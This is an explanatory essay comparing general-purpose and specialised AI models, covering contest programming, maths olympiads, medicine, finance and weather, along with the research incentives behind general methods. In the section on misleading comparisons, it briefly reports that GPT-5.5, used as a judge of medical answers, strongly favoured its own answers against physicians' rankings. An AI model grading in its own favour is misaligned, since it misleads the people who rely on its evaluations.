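The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) gives secondary-school students six problems worth 100 points each. Students can submit up to 50 programs per problem and earn partial credit for subtasks, which are often easier versions of the problem. In 2024 OpenAI entered o1-ioi, which it had adapted from its general reasoning model o1. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how the company continued o1's reinforcement learning on hard programming problems and how its engineers designed a method for choosing which programs to submit. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask, along with inputs to test them on. The engineers' software grouped programs that gave identical outputs, ranked the groups using a formula tuned on earlier olympiads, and submitted the most promising programs.

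o1-ioi earned 213 points, about the middle of the field. Submitting 50 programs at random would have earned about 156. OpenAI later ran o3, a newer general model, on the same problems, generating only about 1,000 programs per problem and submitting the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation. o3 scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. During training, it had learned some of the checks that engineers had built by hand for o1-ioi, such as writing a slow but simple program and comparing its outputs with those of a faster one.

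However, o3 also had far more training than o1, and the version tested here had more recent training data. The comparison therefore can't show which approach makes better use of a given budget. But it shows how quickly a specialised system can become outdated, since less than six months passed between the olympiad and OpenAI's report on o3.

OpenAI's o1 had a rating of 1673 on Codeforces, a programming contest website. Extra training on programming raised the rating to 1807, and adding the selection method raised it to 2214. OpenAI's o3 reached 2724 without that method.

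Hand-built selection can still help a general model. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) tested gpt-oss-120b, a general OpenAI model that anyone can download, on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics. They generated 5,000 programs per subtask. Submissions chosen at random scored 300 points, while those chosen through a tournament, in which the model compared pairs of programs, scored 447, just above the gold threshold of 438. OpenAI also announced a gold-medal score that year, equivalent to sixth place among the human contestants, and said it had not trained any of its models specifically for the olympiad.

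*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison, because it measures the same models before and after specialisation. The NVIDIA team started with a small general model, Nemotron-3-Nano, fine-tuned it on 1.2 million worked solutions to contest problems, and then applied reinforcement learning. With one program per problem, its score on the 2025 olympiad rose from 130 to 280 after fine-tuning and to 291 after reinforcement learning. The team also fine-tuned a much larger model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, on fewer examples. The table converts the paper's percentages to points out of 600.

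| Model | Specialised for contests? | IOI 2025 score, one program per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano (30 billion parameters) | No | 130 |
| gpt-oss-120b | No | 244 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra (550 billion parameters) | No | 273 |
| Nano-CC | Yes | 291 |
| Ultra-CC | Yes | 304 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | No | 332 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | No | 341 |
| GLM-5.2 | No | 396 |

After specialisation, the small model outperformed an unspecialised model 18 times its size, which greatly reduces the cost of running contest programs. But three general models still did better, and the large Nemotron model gained only 31 points from its own fine-tuning, probably because it already had much of the skill.

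The NVIDIA team then added a procedure called GenCorrect. In each of five rounds, the model writes up to 200 programs per problem, the software submits ten, and their scores guide the next round. This raised Nano-CC's score to 468 points and Ultra-CC's to 502.

A version of Ultra-CC built for the 2026 olympiad ran during the contest on up to 760 graphics processors and scored 535.4. *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (People's Daily, 2026) reports that the best human, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27. The final adjustments for the competition may have made little difference, since five later runs with the standard GenCorrect procedure averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8.

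The winning specialised system was built on general models. NVIDIA fine-tuned one general model on worked solutions written by another, GLM-5.2, which is a form of distillation. The specialised model still scored lower than GLM-5.2 on the 2025 problems with one program per problem (59.4% against 66.0%). The main results don't include GLM-5.2 with GenCorrect, so it is hard to tell whether the contest training was needed or whether a strong general model would have done as well with the same selection procedure.

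### Mathematics

Specialised systems led AI's early progress at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so it could practise on huge numbers of problems without a human grader. However, people had to translate the olympiad problems into Lean by hand, and the system needed up to three days for some of them, while students have nine hours for all six.

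A year later, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems in ordinary English and finished within the students' time limit. Google had given its model extra training in mathematical reasoning and a collection of good solutions to draw on, so it was partly specialised. Harmonic, a company that builds AI for mathematics, also solved five problems with a system that wrote its proofs in Lean. General models had caught up with specialised ones on this test but had not clearly overtaken them.

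In July 2026, AI achieved a perfect score in a mathematics olympiad for the first time, according to LRT's *Dirbtinis intelektas pasiekė 100 proc. rezultatą prestižinėje matematikos olimpiadoje* (2026). The Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu both announced full marks, the Bahraini newspaper Al-Bilad reported. A perfect score alone isn't enough to determine whether general or specialised training works better, because the score depends on how each company trained its model and how much computation it used.

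General models can write proofs without Lean, but Lean is still useful because it checks every step, whereas a human grader can miss a mistake in a proof written in ordinary language. General models can now write Lean too, which lets them combine broad knowledge with an exact, narrow checker.

### Medicine

Early tests favoured specialised models for reading hospital records. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that small models pretrained on clinical notes matched or beat much larger models trained on general text. The result is plausible because doctors' notes are full of abbreviations and fragments, and privacy rules keep most of them off the public web.

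General models soon caught up on medical exams. Google adapted its general models into Med-PaLM and then Med-PaLM 2, which scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of US medical licensing exams. Microsoft researchers then reached 90.2% using GPT-4 with no additional medical training, according to *From Medprompt to o1* (2024). They showed the model similar questions with answers, had it write out its reasoning, and used the most common answer from several attempts. OpenAI's o1-preview later did better without these techniques, much as o3 did better at programming without a hand-built method for selecting solutions.

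By 2025 most medical models trailed general ones even on clinical text. *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark of such text, attributes this partly to outdated base models. It also notes that developers had mostly trained the medical models on research papers, which differ greatly from patient records.

MedGemma, a family of models that Google adapted from its general Gemma 3 models, did better than most. The table shows results from *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026). The figures are percentages of correct answers, except those for chest X-rays, which are F1 scores out of 100. An F1 score falls if a model misses real findings or reports false ones.

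| Task | MedGemma 27B (adapted) | Gemma 3 27B (its base) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (much larger, general) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing-style exam questions | 86.2 | 74.9 | 93.9 |
| Harder expert questions, text only | 25.7 | 15.7 | 43.1 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 49.9 | 26.2 | 37.0 |
| Tissue slides | 71.6 | 42.2 | 42.7 |
| Skin conditions | 71.7 | 66.9 | 81.0 |
| Retina photographs | 75.3 | 20.3 | 27.7 |

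MedGemma, the adapted model, beat its base on every task in the table. It lost to the larger general model on written questions but won on most kinds of image. A likely reason is that general training data includes many medical textbooks but few retina photographs labelled by specialists. Google had trained MedGemma on other images from the retina, skin and tissue collections used in the tests, which may have helped it. Google had not trained it on the collection that supplied the CheXpert X-rays, so its lead there is stronger evidence.

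*PsychiatryBench* found a similar division within psychiatry. MedGemma averaged 78.5%, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 80.2%, and was among the best at classifying specific disorders. It compared less well on open-ended work, scoring 81.7% on writing management plans, while leading general models scored about 96% on this kind of work.

Researchers disagree more sharply about OpenEvidence, a reference tool for doctors that uses a language model trained on medical literature. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes a study from the hospital system NYU Langone in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed OpenEvidence and a similar tool from UpToDate. Three AI models judged the answers to 500 published test questions, and doctors judged the answers to 100 real questions from physicians. OpenEvidence called for a retraction, saying that the general models could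 have been trained on the published answers and that the researchers had once asked for access to its system to build a rival product. The lead researcher stood by the study and its disclosures.

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found the opposite. They had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 without knowing which system wrote them. For accuracy, physicians preferred OpenEvidence's answer more often than its rival's, by 25 percentage points. The margins were about −2 for Claude and Gemini and −21 for GPT-5.5. Longer answers tended to get better accuracy ratings, and GPT-5.5 usually wrote the shorter answer. But length can't explain OpenEvidence's lead over Claude and Gemini, whose answers were about as long.

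Each study took its real questions from users who already preferred one of the two kinds of AI. The NYU team took theirs from a workplace version of ChatGPT, and Feng and colleagues took most of theirs from OpenEvidence. When Feng and colleagues used questions from HealthBench, an existing benchmark, OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy fell from 25 points to 14. OpenEvidence also ran the survey and paid the physicians, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed it.

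The two results could both be right if doctors bring different questions to different tools. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a research centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose but takes tricky cases to a general model. Both studies also compare finished products, so OpenEvidence's lead could come from its choice of sources or the layout of its answers as much as from medical training. Feng and colleagues gave the general models little guidance on how to answer a doctor.

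### Finance

Finance followed a similar path, but its best-known early model, BloombergGPT, was partly general from the start. The data company Bloomberg trained it in 2023 on general text as well as 363 billion tokens of financial text. It led on several tasks, such as classifying financial news. *InvestPhilBench* (2026) reviews this line of work and finds that financial training brings large gains on simple tasks, such as judging whether news is good or bad for a company. General models such as GPT-4o still outperformed smaller finance models on complex reasoning. Because the general models were also larger, it is hard to tell how much of their advantage came from broader training.

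A newer base model can matter more than financial training. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested whether models could find errors in financial documents. The finance model Dianjin-R1-7B had an F1 score of 15.8, higher than that of the general model it was adapted from. Qwen3-8B, a newer general model of about the same size, scored 40.0. As with specialised chips, improvements in general models soon outweighed the gains from specialisation.

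Developers can reduce this problem by starting from a recent model. *Agentar-Fin-R1* (2025) describes finance models that were adapted from Qwen3 and outperformed general reasoning models, including Qwen3 itself, on financial tests. The larger version also kept its general skills, scoring 93.8 on a set of mathematics problems. These are the developers' own results, and developers can choose tests that suit their training data.

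Predicting how share prices will react to company filings is a harder test. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) compared finance models with general ones, giving both the same information. It scored each model by the correlation between its ranking of stocks and the ranking of their actual returns. Finance models had a small but reliable advantage on one of the two return horizons (0.006 to 0.013 when the models could see the filings) and no reliable advantage on the other. A general Qwen model had the best single score on each horizon, 0.077 and 0.057.

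The same comparison included pairs of related models. The finance model Fin-o1-8B beat the general Qwen3-8B in all five tests on one horizon and lost four of five on the other. Fino1-14B lost all five tests to Qwen2.5-14B on the horizon where finance models did better as a group. Financial training can therefore make a model worse at a financial task, perhaps because the training material, often financial questions and answers, has little to do with predicting returns.

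### Where task-specific systems still lead

Predicting the shape of a protein from its sequence is one of the clearest successes for task-specific AI. In a 2020 competition, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the positions of protein backbones with a typical error of about one ångström, roughly the width of an atom. The next-best method had a typical error of nearly three ångströms. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, drugs and other molecules.

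In 2023 Google DeepMind's weather model GraphCast beat the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 90% of 1,380 measures. It produced a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on one chip. In February 2025 the centre began running its own neural network as a regular service alongside its physics-based system.

These records compare task-specific AI with physics simulations and other specialised programs, so they don't directly measure its lead over general-purpose models. But few people would ask a language model to write out a global forecast, because it would be too expensive. GraphCast predicts more than 200 numbers at each of about a million points on the globe for every six-hour step. At three tokens per number, a language model would need about 700 million tokens to write out one step. At 15 cents per million tokens, each step would cost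 about $100, and the 40 steps of a ten-day forecast would cost over $4,000, even if the model produced all the right numbers.

Protein prediction and weather forecasting both use measurements, such as atom positions and air pressure, instead of text. Scientists spent decades collecting this data in a consistent form, and they can check predictions against new measurements. The tasks also stay the same for years, and good answers are valuable enough to justify paying for a dedicated system. Knowledge of contracts or French grammar adds little, so s in the earlier calculation, the share of training on other tasks that helps, is close to zero.

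Some breadth within a field helps. Microsoft pretrained its Aurora model on more than a million hours of varied weather and climate data, then fine-tuned it separately for air pollution, ocean waves and the paths of tropical storms. Language models are trained in the same two stages, but Aurora applies them within a single science. General-purpose models can also use specialised systems as tools, for example by running AlphaFold and explaining the result to a biologist.

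Task-specific models can also outperform general ones on more routine tasks. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a system that sorts patients' online messages by what the patients need, such as a prescription refill. The researchers fine-tuned MacBERT, a model with 0.1 billion parameters, on the hospital's own messages. It beat both a general model with 7 billion parameters and a medical language model. The medical model had an F1 score of only 0.595 out of 1 because, despite its extensive drug knowledge, it had not learned the hospital's message categories.

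The researchers acknowledge that the test favoured MacBERT, the only model trained on the hospital's data. Giving the general model the sorting rules and some labelled examples might have closed much of the gap. The small model would probably still be cheaper, because it is about one-seventieth of the size. *FinBERT2* (2025) makes the same case for labelling financial reports, and recommends small specialised models for such work and large general ones for writing text.

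### A simulated market with generalists and specialists

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) has AI agents compete for each step of a task, whereas most tests give one model the whole task. At each step, the highest bidder among the agents that recognise something they can do gets to act. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and the agent whose action successfully completes the task collects a reward. Agents that take useful early steps therefore earn money from those that build on their work. Agents also pay rent. Those that run out of money are removed, while rich ones produce slightly altered copies of themselves.

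In one experiment, AI agents used four tools to answer questions about companies. Each specialist could use only one tool, such as a search of company filings. The researchers then added a generalist that could use all four. The number of generalists rose briefly after about 11 tasks but soon fell back to one, while two groups of specialists each grew to between five and eight agents. The researchers think the specialists did better because they had developed precise instructions for one tool, while the generalist's instructions covered too many situations in too little detail.

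This is evidence for dividing up work, but it is little evidence for or against training specialised models. All the agents ran on the same general-purpose model with unchanged weights, and differed only in their instructions, tools and bids. No specialist was trained separately, so the results leave out the cost of training, which is the main cost of specialisation in the earlier worked example. A real generalist could also rewrite its instructions for each step, and would then behave much like the specialists.

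The market's advantage over a single agent is also less certain than the headline results suggest. On a set of mathematics problems, the market of specialists averaged 43.9%, below the 51.9% scored by a single agent with no restrictions, although the market's best run reached 57.0%. On the financial questions, the market did better on average, at 52.5% compared with 45.0%.

In another of their experiments, general-purpose models beat specialised software. The task was to arrange calculations on a chip to minimise energy use multiplied by running time. DOSA, a program designed for this job, scored 80.2, where lower is better. A single agent running on Gemma 4, a general language model, scored 43.1, and the market scored 39.3. In this task, unlike in weather forecasting, a model can propose an arrangement, measure the result and try again.

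### How these comparisons can mislead

Unequal computing budgets affect many of these results. Sellergren and colleagues report that the larger MedGemma used extra computation when answering text questions, but don't say whether its base model did. Part of MedGemma's 11-point gain on exam questions may therefore come from that computation instead of medical training. A fair test of specialisation would take two copies of one model, spend the same amount on broad training for one and narrow training for the other, and allow both the same computation per answer. Such tests are rare for the largest models because they require a second expensive training run.

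Equal budgets matter less to a buyer, such as a hospital choosing between an existing general model and a smaller medical one. The hospital only needs to know how well each performs and how much each costs to use.

Comparing models released at different times is just as common a problem. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most medical models did no better than several general ones, but warned that the models came from different generations and had different amounts of training, so the result can't show that medical fine-tuning fails. Slow publication adds to the problem. Google released MedGemma in July 2025, but the journal article comparing it with Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared in October 2026, when newer general models were available. Testing an adapted model against both its own base model and the best current general model would separate the effect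 of specialisation from the effect of model age.

Test leakage occurs when a model has seen the test questions or answers during training. General models are trained on so much of the web that they may well have seen published medical exams, and specialised models built on them inherit the same advantage. New contest problems avoid this, which is why NVIDIA's 2026 result is more convincing than a high score on an old test. A specialised model can also gain an unfair advantage without seeing the answers, for instance if its training images came from the same cameras and were labelled by the same doctors as the test images.

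AI judges create a related problem. When Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5 grade the medical answers, it strongly favoured its own answers, and its rankings tended to be the reverse of the physicians'. Three AI models voting together did little better.

Many comparisons report accuracy but not cost. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial medical assistant, cites a study in which specialised clinical agents were only modestly more accurate than the language models on their own. In some settings, the agents used more than ten times as many tokens and took more than twice as long.

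Whether such a gain is worth paying for depends on the task. Suppose a plain model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly at one cent per question, and a specialised agent answers 83 correctly at ten cents per question. The agent costs $9 more per 100 questions, or $3 for each additional correct answer. A hospital would pay that to avoid a wrong diagnosis, but the mail-order company would not pay it to file one more email correctly.

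## Research incentives: why general methods attract researchers

Rich Sutton argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that growing computation eventually beats human knowledge of a task. General models fitted this pattern when they overtook hand-built contest systems. Many researchers have taken the essay as advice about what to work on.

### Why cheaper computation favours general methods

Sutton argues that over a research project of a year or two, the computation a researcher can afford hardly changes, so the quickest way to improve a program is to add expert knowledge, which works and is satisfying. Over a longer period, computation becomes much cheaper. Methods that can use more of it keep improving, while the expert's rules stop helping and may even get in the way. Sutton names two methods that seem able to use any amount of computation: search, which tries out many possibilities, and learning.

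Rich Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" draws its evidence from the history of AI. In chess, Deep Blue's 1997 victory relied on deep search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go programs succeeded 20 years later by combining search with learning from self-play. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical programs beat programs built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. In computer vision, deep networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features.

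The faster computation grows, the sooner a general method overtakes a specialized one. In a hypothetical example, an expert-built program scores 60 and gains one point a year, while a learning program scores 40 and gains five points each time computation doubles. If computation doubles every two years, the learning program catches up after about 13 years, so a researcher with a three-year grant should choose expert knowledge. The same researcher should choose learning if computation triples every year, because the learning program then catches up in just under three years.

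As with AlphaGo, the methods in these examples were general but each program did only one job, so the essay doesn't show that one trained model should do everything. Goldfeder and colleagues can therefore accept the bitter lesson and still favour specialised AI. They expect developers to need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a system that predicts protein shapes, but they expect the system to still benefit from specialising in proteins.

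### Objections to the bitter lesson

About a week after Sutton's essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that human ingenuity had moved rather than disappeared. The image-recognition networks of the time used convolution, a design that lets a network recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture. People had built that in, and making the network learn it would have required far more computation. People also chose the shape of each network and labelled its training data.

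Later results only partly support Brooks on convolution. In 2020 Google researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to recognise images with very little of the knowledge about images that convolution builds in. It beat the best convolutional networks when trained on about 300 million images, but did worse than comparable ones when trained on about one million. Built-in knowledge is therefore most useful where data is scarce, as it is in many specialised tasks.

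Brooks also objected that only very large companies could pay for so much computation, and that chips were improving more slowly. The second point bears on Sutton's bitter lesson, which assumes that computation keeps getting cheaper for everyone. Much of the growth in computation for the leading models has instead come from larger budgets, so a university department cannot get it just by waiting for prices to fall.

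Another objection concerns reliability. According to *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), the AI researchers Goyal and Bengio argue that a model needs suitable assumptions built into its design to cope reliably with situations unlike its training data, and that more computation alone will not supply those assumptions.

### Does training on one task help with another?

Whether general methods lead to general models depends on transfer. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning to train two mid-sized models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B, on 48,000 mathematics problems. They trained another copy of Qwen for the same number of steps with 5,000 programming problems added. For comparison, they fine-tuned a copy of each model on 40,000 worked solutions by a larger Qwen model. The table gives some of the scores, in percent.

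| Test | Qwen before training | Qwen, maths | Qwen, maths and code | Qwen, worked solutions | Gemma before training | Gemma, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 46.2 | 63.0 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 36.7 | 18.8 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 72.1 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Advanced science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 49.7 | 56.1 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
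| Using software tools | 30.9 | 22.7 | 20.6 | 4.1 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 56.7 | 22.0 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems made Qwen better at programming, planning and science but worse at using tools and following instructions. Gemma, trained on the same problems, got worse at planning and science but better at using tools, possibly because it had already been post-trained, while this version of Qwen had only been pretrained. Replacing some of the mathematics problems with programming problems raised Qwen's score on competition mathematics from 33.1 to 46.2.

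Cheng and colleagues think that reinforcement learning mainly changes how often a model uses methods it already knows. For each of 240 questions, they compared 16 answers from Qwen before mathematics training with 16 after it. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the original model used three methods, while the trained model used the same one all 16 times. But across all the questions, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that the original had not used on the same question.

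Their theory can explain why training on one task may help or harm performance on another. Suppose that on a new task the original model chooses method A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and that only B and C work. If it carries out each method perfectly, it succeeds half the time. In the idealised case, training leaves only the methods that the training problems favoured, in their old proportions. Success then falls to 37.5% (0.3 ÷ 0.8) if A and B remain, and rises to 100% if B and C remain. The share s in the earlier calculation, which measured how much training on one task helps another, therefore differs between tasks and between models.

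Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, had reached a more optimistic conclusion about reinforcement learning with the same version of Qwen. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the model's programming score from 29.7% to 40.6% and barely changed its instruction-following score, which went from 69.2% to 70.0%. Fine-tuning on worked solutions instead lowered programming to 21.9% and instruction following to 42.3%. They saw a similar contrast between the two training methods in more than 20 published models. Cheng and colleagues used problems from the same collection, but their Qwen lost 6.6 points on instruction following. Reinforcement learning seems to do less harm than fine-tuning on worked solutions, but it is not always harmless.

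### One broad model against five narrow ones

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) gives a more direct comparison. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 14 million varied examples. They then used reinforcement learning to make five specialists, one each for mathematics, programming, science, following instructions and using tools. They trained another copy in all five areas at once.

The mixed model beat the relevant specialist on six of nine tests. On the 2024 competition mathematics test, for example, it scored 81.2%, against 77.7% for the mathematics specialist. It lost to the programming specialist by about two points on each of the two programming tests. With similar amounts of computation, mixed training scored 4.15 points higher on average than specialist training.

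The amount of computation needed depended on how many skills the developer wanted. Mixed training took about 10,050 GPU hours. Training the five specialists and distilling them into one model took about 17,230 GPU hours and gave similar scores. But the programming specialist alone took only 6,400 GPU hours, so a buyer who needed only that skill could have had a model slightly better at programming for 36% less computation than mixed training.

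This experiment tests sharing only in the last stage of training. All five specialists had the same broad pretraining and fine-tuning, so the result provides little evidence about narrow models trained from scratch.

Training on a mix of subjects can also avoid the losses caused by training on them one after another. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a model trained on science and then on mathematics lost much of its science performance, while a model trained on mathematics first mostly kept its mathematics performance. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on logic puzzles improved performance in mathematics but not in programming.

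A specialist model may be better defined by the reasoning methods in its training data than by the subject. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) compared training on problems that shared a topic with the test problems with training on problems that shared a solution method. Sharing a method worked better in all 40 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 points in one set of experiments and 14.3 in another. A narrow geometry model might therefore benefit from training on algebra problems that require the same kind of reasoning.

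### Many languages in one model

Languages allow a more exact measurement, because a researcher can add them one at a time. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters and more than 400 languages. Adding languages tends to make a model worse at each one, which researchers call the "curse of multilinguality". Longpre and colleagues describe the effect with the formula

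L = L∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β

L is the model's error in predicting text in one language, and L∞ is the part of that error that no amount of training removes. K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training text per language. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. The fit gave φ = 0.11, so adding languages leaves less of the model's capacity for each one. Each language also needs slightly less text of its own (ψ = −0.04), because the model learns from text in the others.

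A model that covers four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them must be 1.4 times as large and train on 2.74 times as much text in total. Training computation grows with the product of the two, so it rises 3.84-fold. Training four separate models of the original kind would raise it fourfold, so using a single model saves only 4%. By the same formula, one model for 100 languages would take about 13% less computation to train than 100 single-language models, but it would have three times as many parameters as each of them and cost more to run for every answer.

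On training and running costs alone, this is fairly good evidence for separate models. The stronger argument for pooling is that each language needs less text, 32% less in the fourfold case, which helps most where little text exists. The formula also measures only how well a model predicts text in each language, not how well it translates between them.

Longpre and colleagues studied when a developer building a model for one language should start from a multilingual model. At 2 billion parameters, fine-tuning the multilingual model worked better with fewer than about 144 billion tokens of training, and starting from scratch worked better with more than about 283 billion. Between those amounts, the better choice depended on the language. Broad training helps specialists most when they have little data of their own. Better multilingual models could move these thresholds.

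Adding languages reduced performance less in larger models. If that holds for other kinds of task, general models become a better choice as they grow, and experiments on small models understate their advantages.

### What narrow fine-tuning makes a model forget

A developer who fine-tunes a general model may lose some of its abilities. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared 19 fine-tuned models with the general models they came from. Fine-tuning for mathematics raised the average score on a competition test from 11.3% to 56.0%, but across all 19 models, general skills fell by an average of 33.2 points. Models fine-tuned to estimate the nutrients in a meal gave a carbohydrate figure for the message "Hello, world!". They recognised only 22.6% of non-food messages as such, down from 98.8% before fine-tuning.

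One remedy for a specialist model's weaker instruction following is to pair it with a general model. The specialist answers first, and the general model reads that answer and writes the final reply. In mathematics, this kept the competition score at 53.8% and raised instruction following from 52.7% to 69.8%, close to the general model's 71.3%. Pairing a small nutrition model with Google's much stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash reduced the average error to 14.1, from 17.4 for Gemini alone, and also beat the nutrition model alone. Every reply requires running two models, so the method suits tasks where accuracy matters more than running cost.

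*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) found much less forgetting. It examined almost 30 combinations of model and later training, and counted the questions that a model answered correctly before the training and wrongly after it, correcting for lucky guesses. Losses were mostly low to moderate, and larger models generally forgot less.

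The two studies differ partly because they measured different things. Harmon and colleagues mostly asked multiple-choice questions about knowledge, while many of Tang and colleagues' tests depended on the form of the reply, such as answering in the user's language. Some apparent forgetting is probably a problem with the form of the answers. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, both models fine-tuned on worked solutions scored zero on a yes-or-no test where guessing would be right about half the time. They more likely stopped giving answers the scoring program could read than lost all relevant knowledge.

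Developers can also reduce forgetting by changing how they train. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that rehearsing text similar to the original training data greatly reduced forgetting, and that the model could generate this text itself. This worked only if the model had enough capacity, and most experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports that making smaller changes to the model when its errors are large reduced forgetting by 93% on average.

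Forgetting matters little to the mail-order company, whose classifier only has to sort email, but it is a serious problem for a product that lets users type whatever they like.

### The hardware lottery

Researchers also choose methods that run well on the machines they have. Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) uses its title to describe cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Researchers had known many of the main ideas behind neural networks since the 1980s, for example, but the approach took off only once they could train the networks on graphics processors.

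Suppose method B needs half as many calculations as method A, but the available chip does A's calculations ten times as fast as B's. B then takes five times as long as A, and a researcher who times both will probably drop it. If everyone drops it, no chip maker has a reason to build a chip that suits it.

Hooker warns that specialised chips make it more expensive to try unusual ideas. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies this warning to language models. Chip designers now optimise for transformers, which usually generate one token after another, and this could hold back text diffusion, a method that refines many words at once. Researchers can also influence chip makers. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) urges researchers to develop methods for chips that are not yet widely available, which would give manufacturers a market to build for.

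The hardware lottery explains the success of large neural networks better than the success of general-purpose models, because task-specific models such as AlphaFold and GraphCast run on the same kinds of chip as language models. The explanation is also hard to test, because nobody knows how well the neglected ideas would have done on chips designed for them.

### Who does the research, and who pays

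*A Narrowing of AI Research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) suggests that companies have pulled AI research towards methods that need a lot of computation. It analysed the topics of AI papers posted online and found that their variety had stopped growing in recent years. Papers with company authors covered a narrower range of topics than university papers and had more influence on later work. Company researchers concentrated on deep learning that needs large amounts of data and computation, and worked less on other methods and on applications such as health.

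Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023) that about 70% of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. They also found that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Before 2017, companies, alone or with universities, held the best result on 62% of the benchmarks examined, and from 2020 they held it on 91%. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, which covers a broader group of "notable" models, attributes nearly 90% of those released in 2024 to industry, up from about 60% in 2023.

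These figures could mean that general methods attract money because they work better, or that they look better because they have more money. Suppose two methods are equally good, and each gains five points for every tenfold increase in spending. The one with 100 times the budget will score ten points higher, and a researcher reading the results will conclude that it is the better method.

Comparisons at equal budgets can separate the two explanations. Broad training performed better with similar computation in *To Mix or To Merge*, which is evidence in its favour, but it barely saved computation in Longpre and colleagues' language experiments. Both comparisons used small models, and hardly anyone funds specialised models at the scale of the largest general ones. *The Illusion of Replacement*, which reviews nine kinds of structured data, also finds that the controlled experiments needed to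 settle the question are still missing.

Free models give university researchers another reason to study general systems. Cheng, Huan, Tang, Harmon and their colleagues all experimented on versions of Alibaba's Qwen, and *To Mix or To Merge* also reports experiments on Qwen. None of these researchers had to pay for pretraining. A researcher who wanted to train a specialised model from scratch would have no comparable head start, so companies that release free models influence what universities study even when they don't fund the work.

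### Prestige and stated goals

Some companies aimed at generality long before they had a general product to sell. OpenAI's 2018 charter says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, and defines such intelligence in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". DeepMind's founders spoke of solving intelligence first and then using it to solve everything else. Such goals probably attracted researchers who shared them, but both companies still built task-specific systems. DeepMind made AlphaGo and AlphaFold, and OpenAI spent years on a system that played one video game, Dota 2.

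Benchmarks gave researchers a more immediate reason to build broad models. GLUE, a set of nine language tests from 2018, combined its results into a single score. Some of the tests came with very little training data, so a model that carried knowledge from one task to another had an advantage. MMLU, from 2020, covered 57 subjects, so a model that excelled in only one of them would have had a poor overall score.

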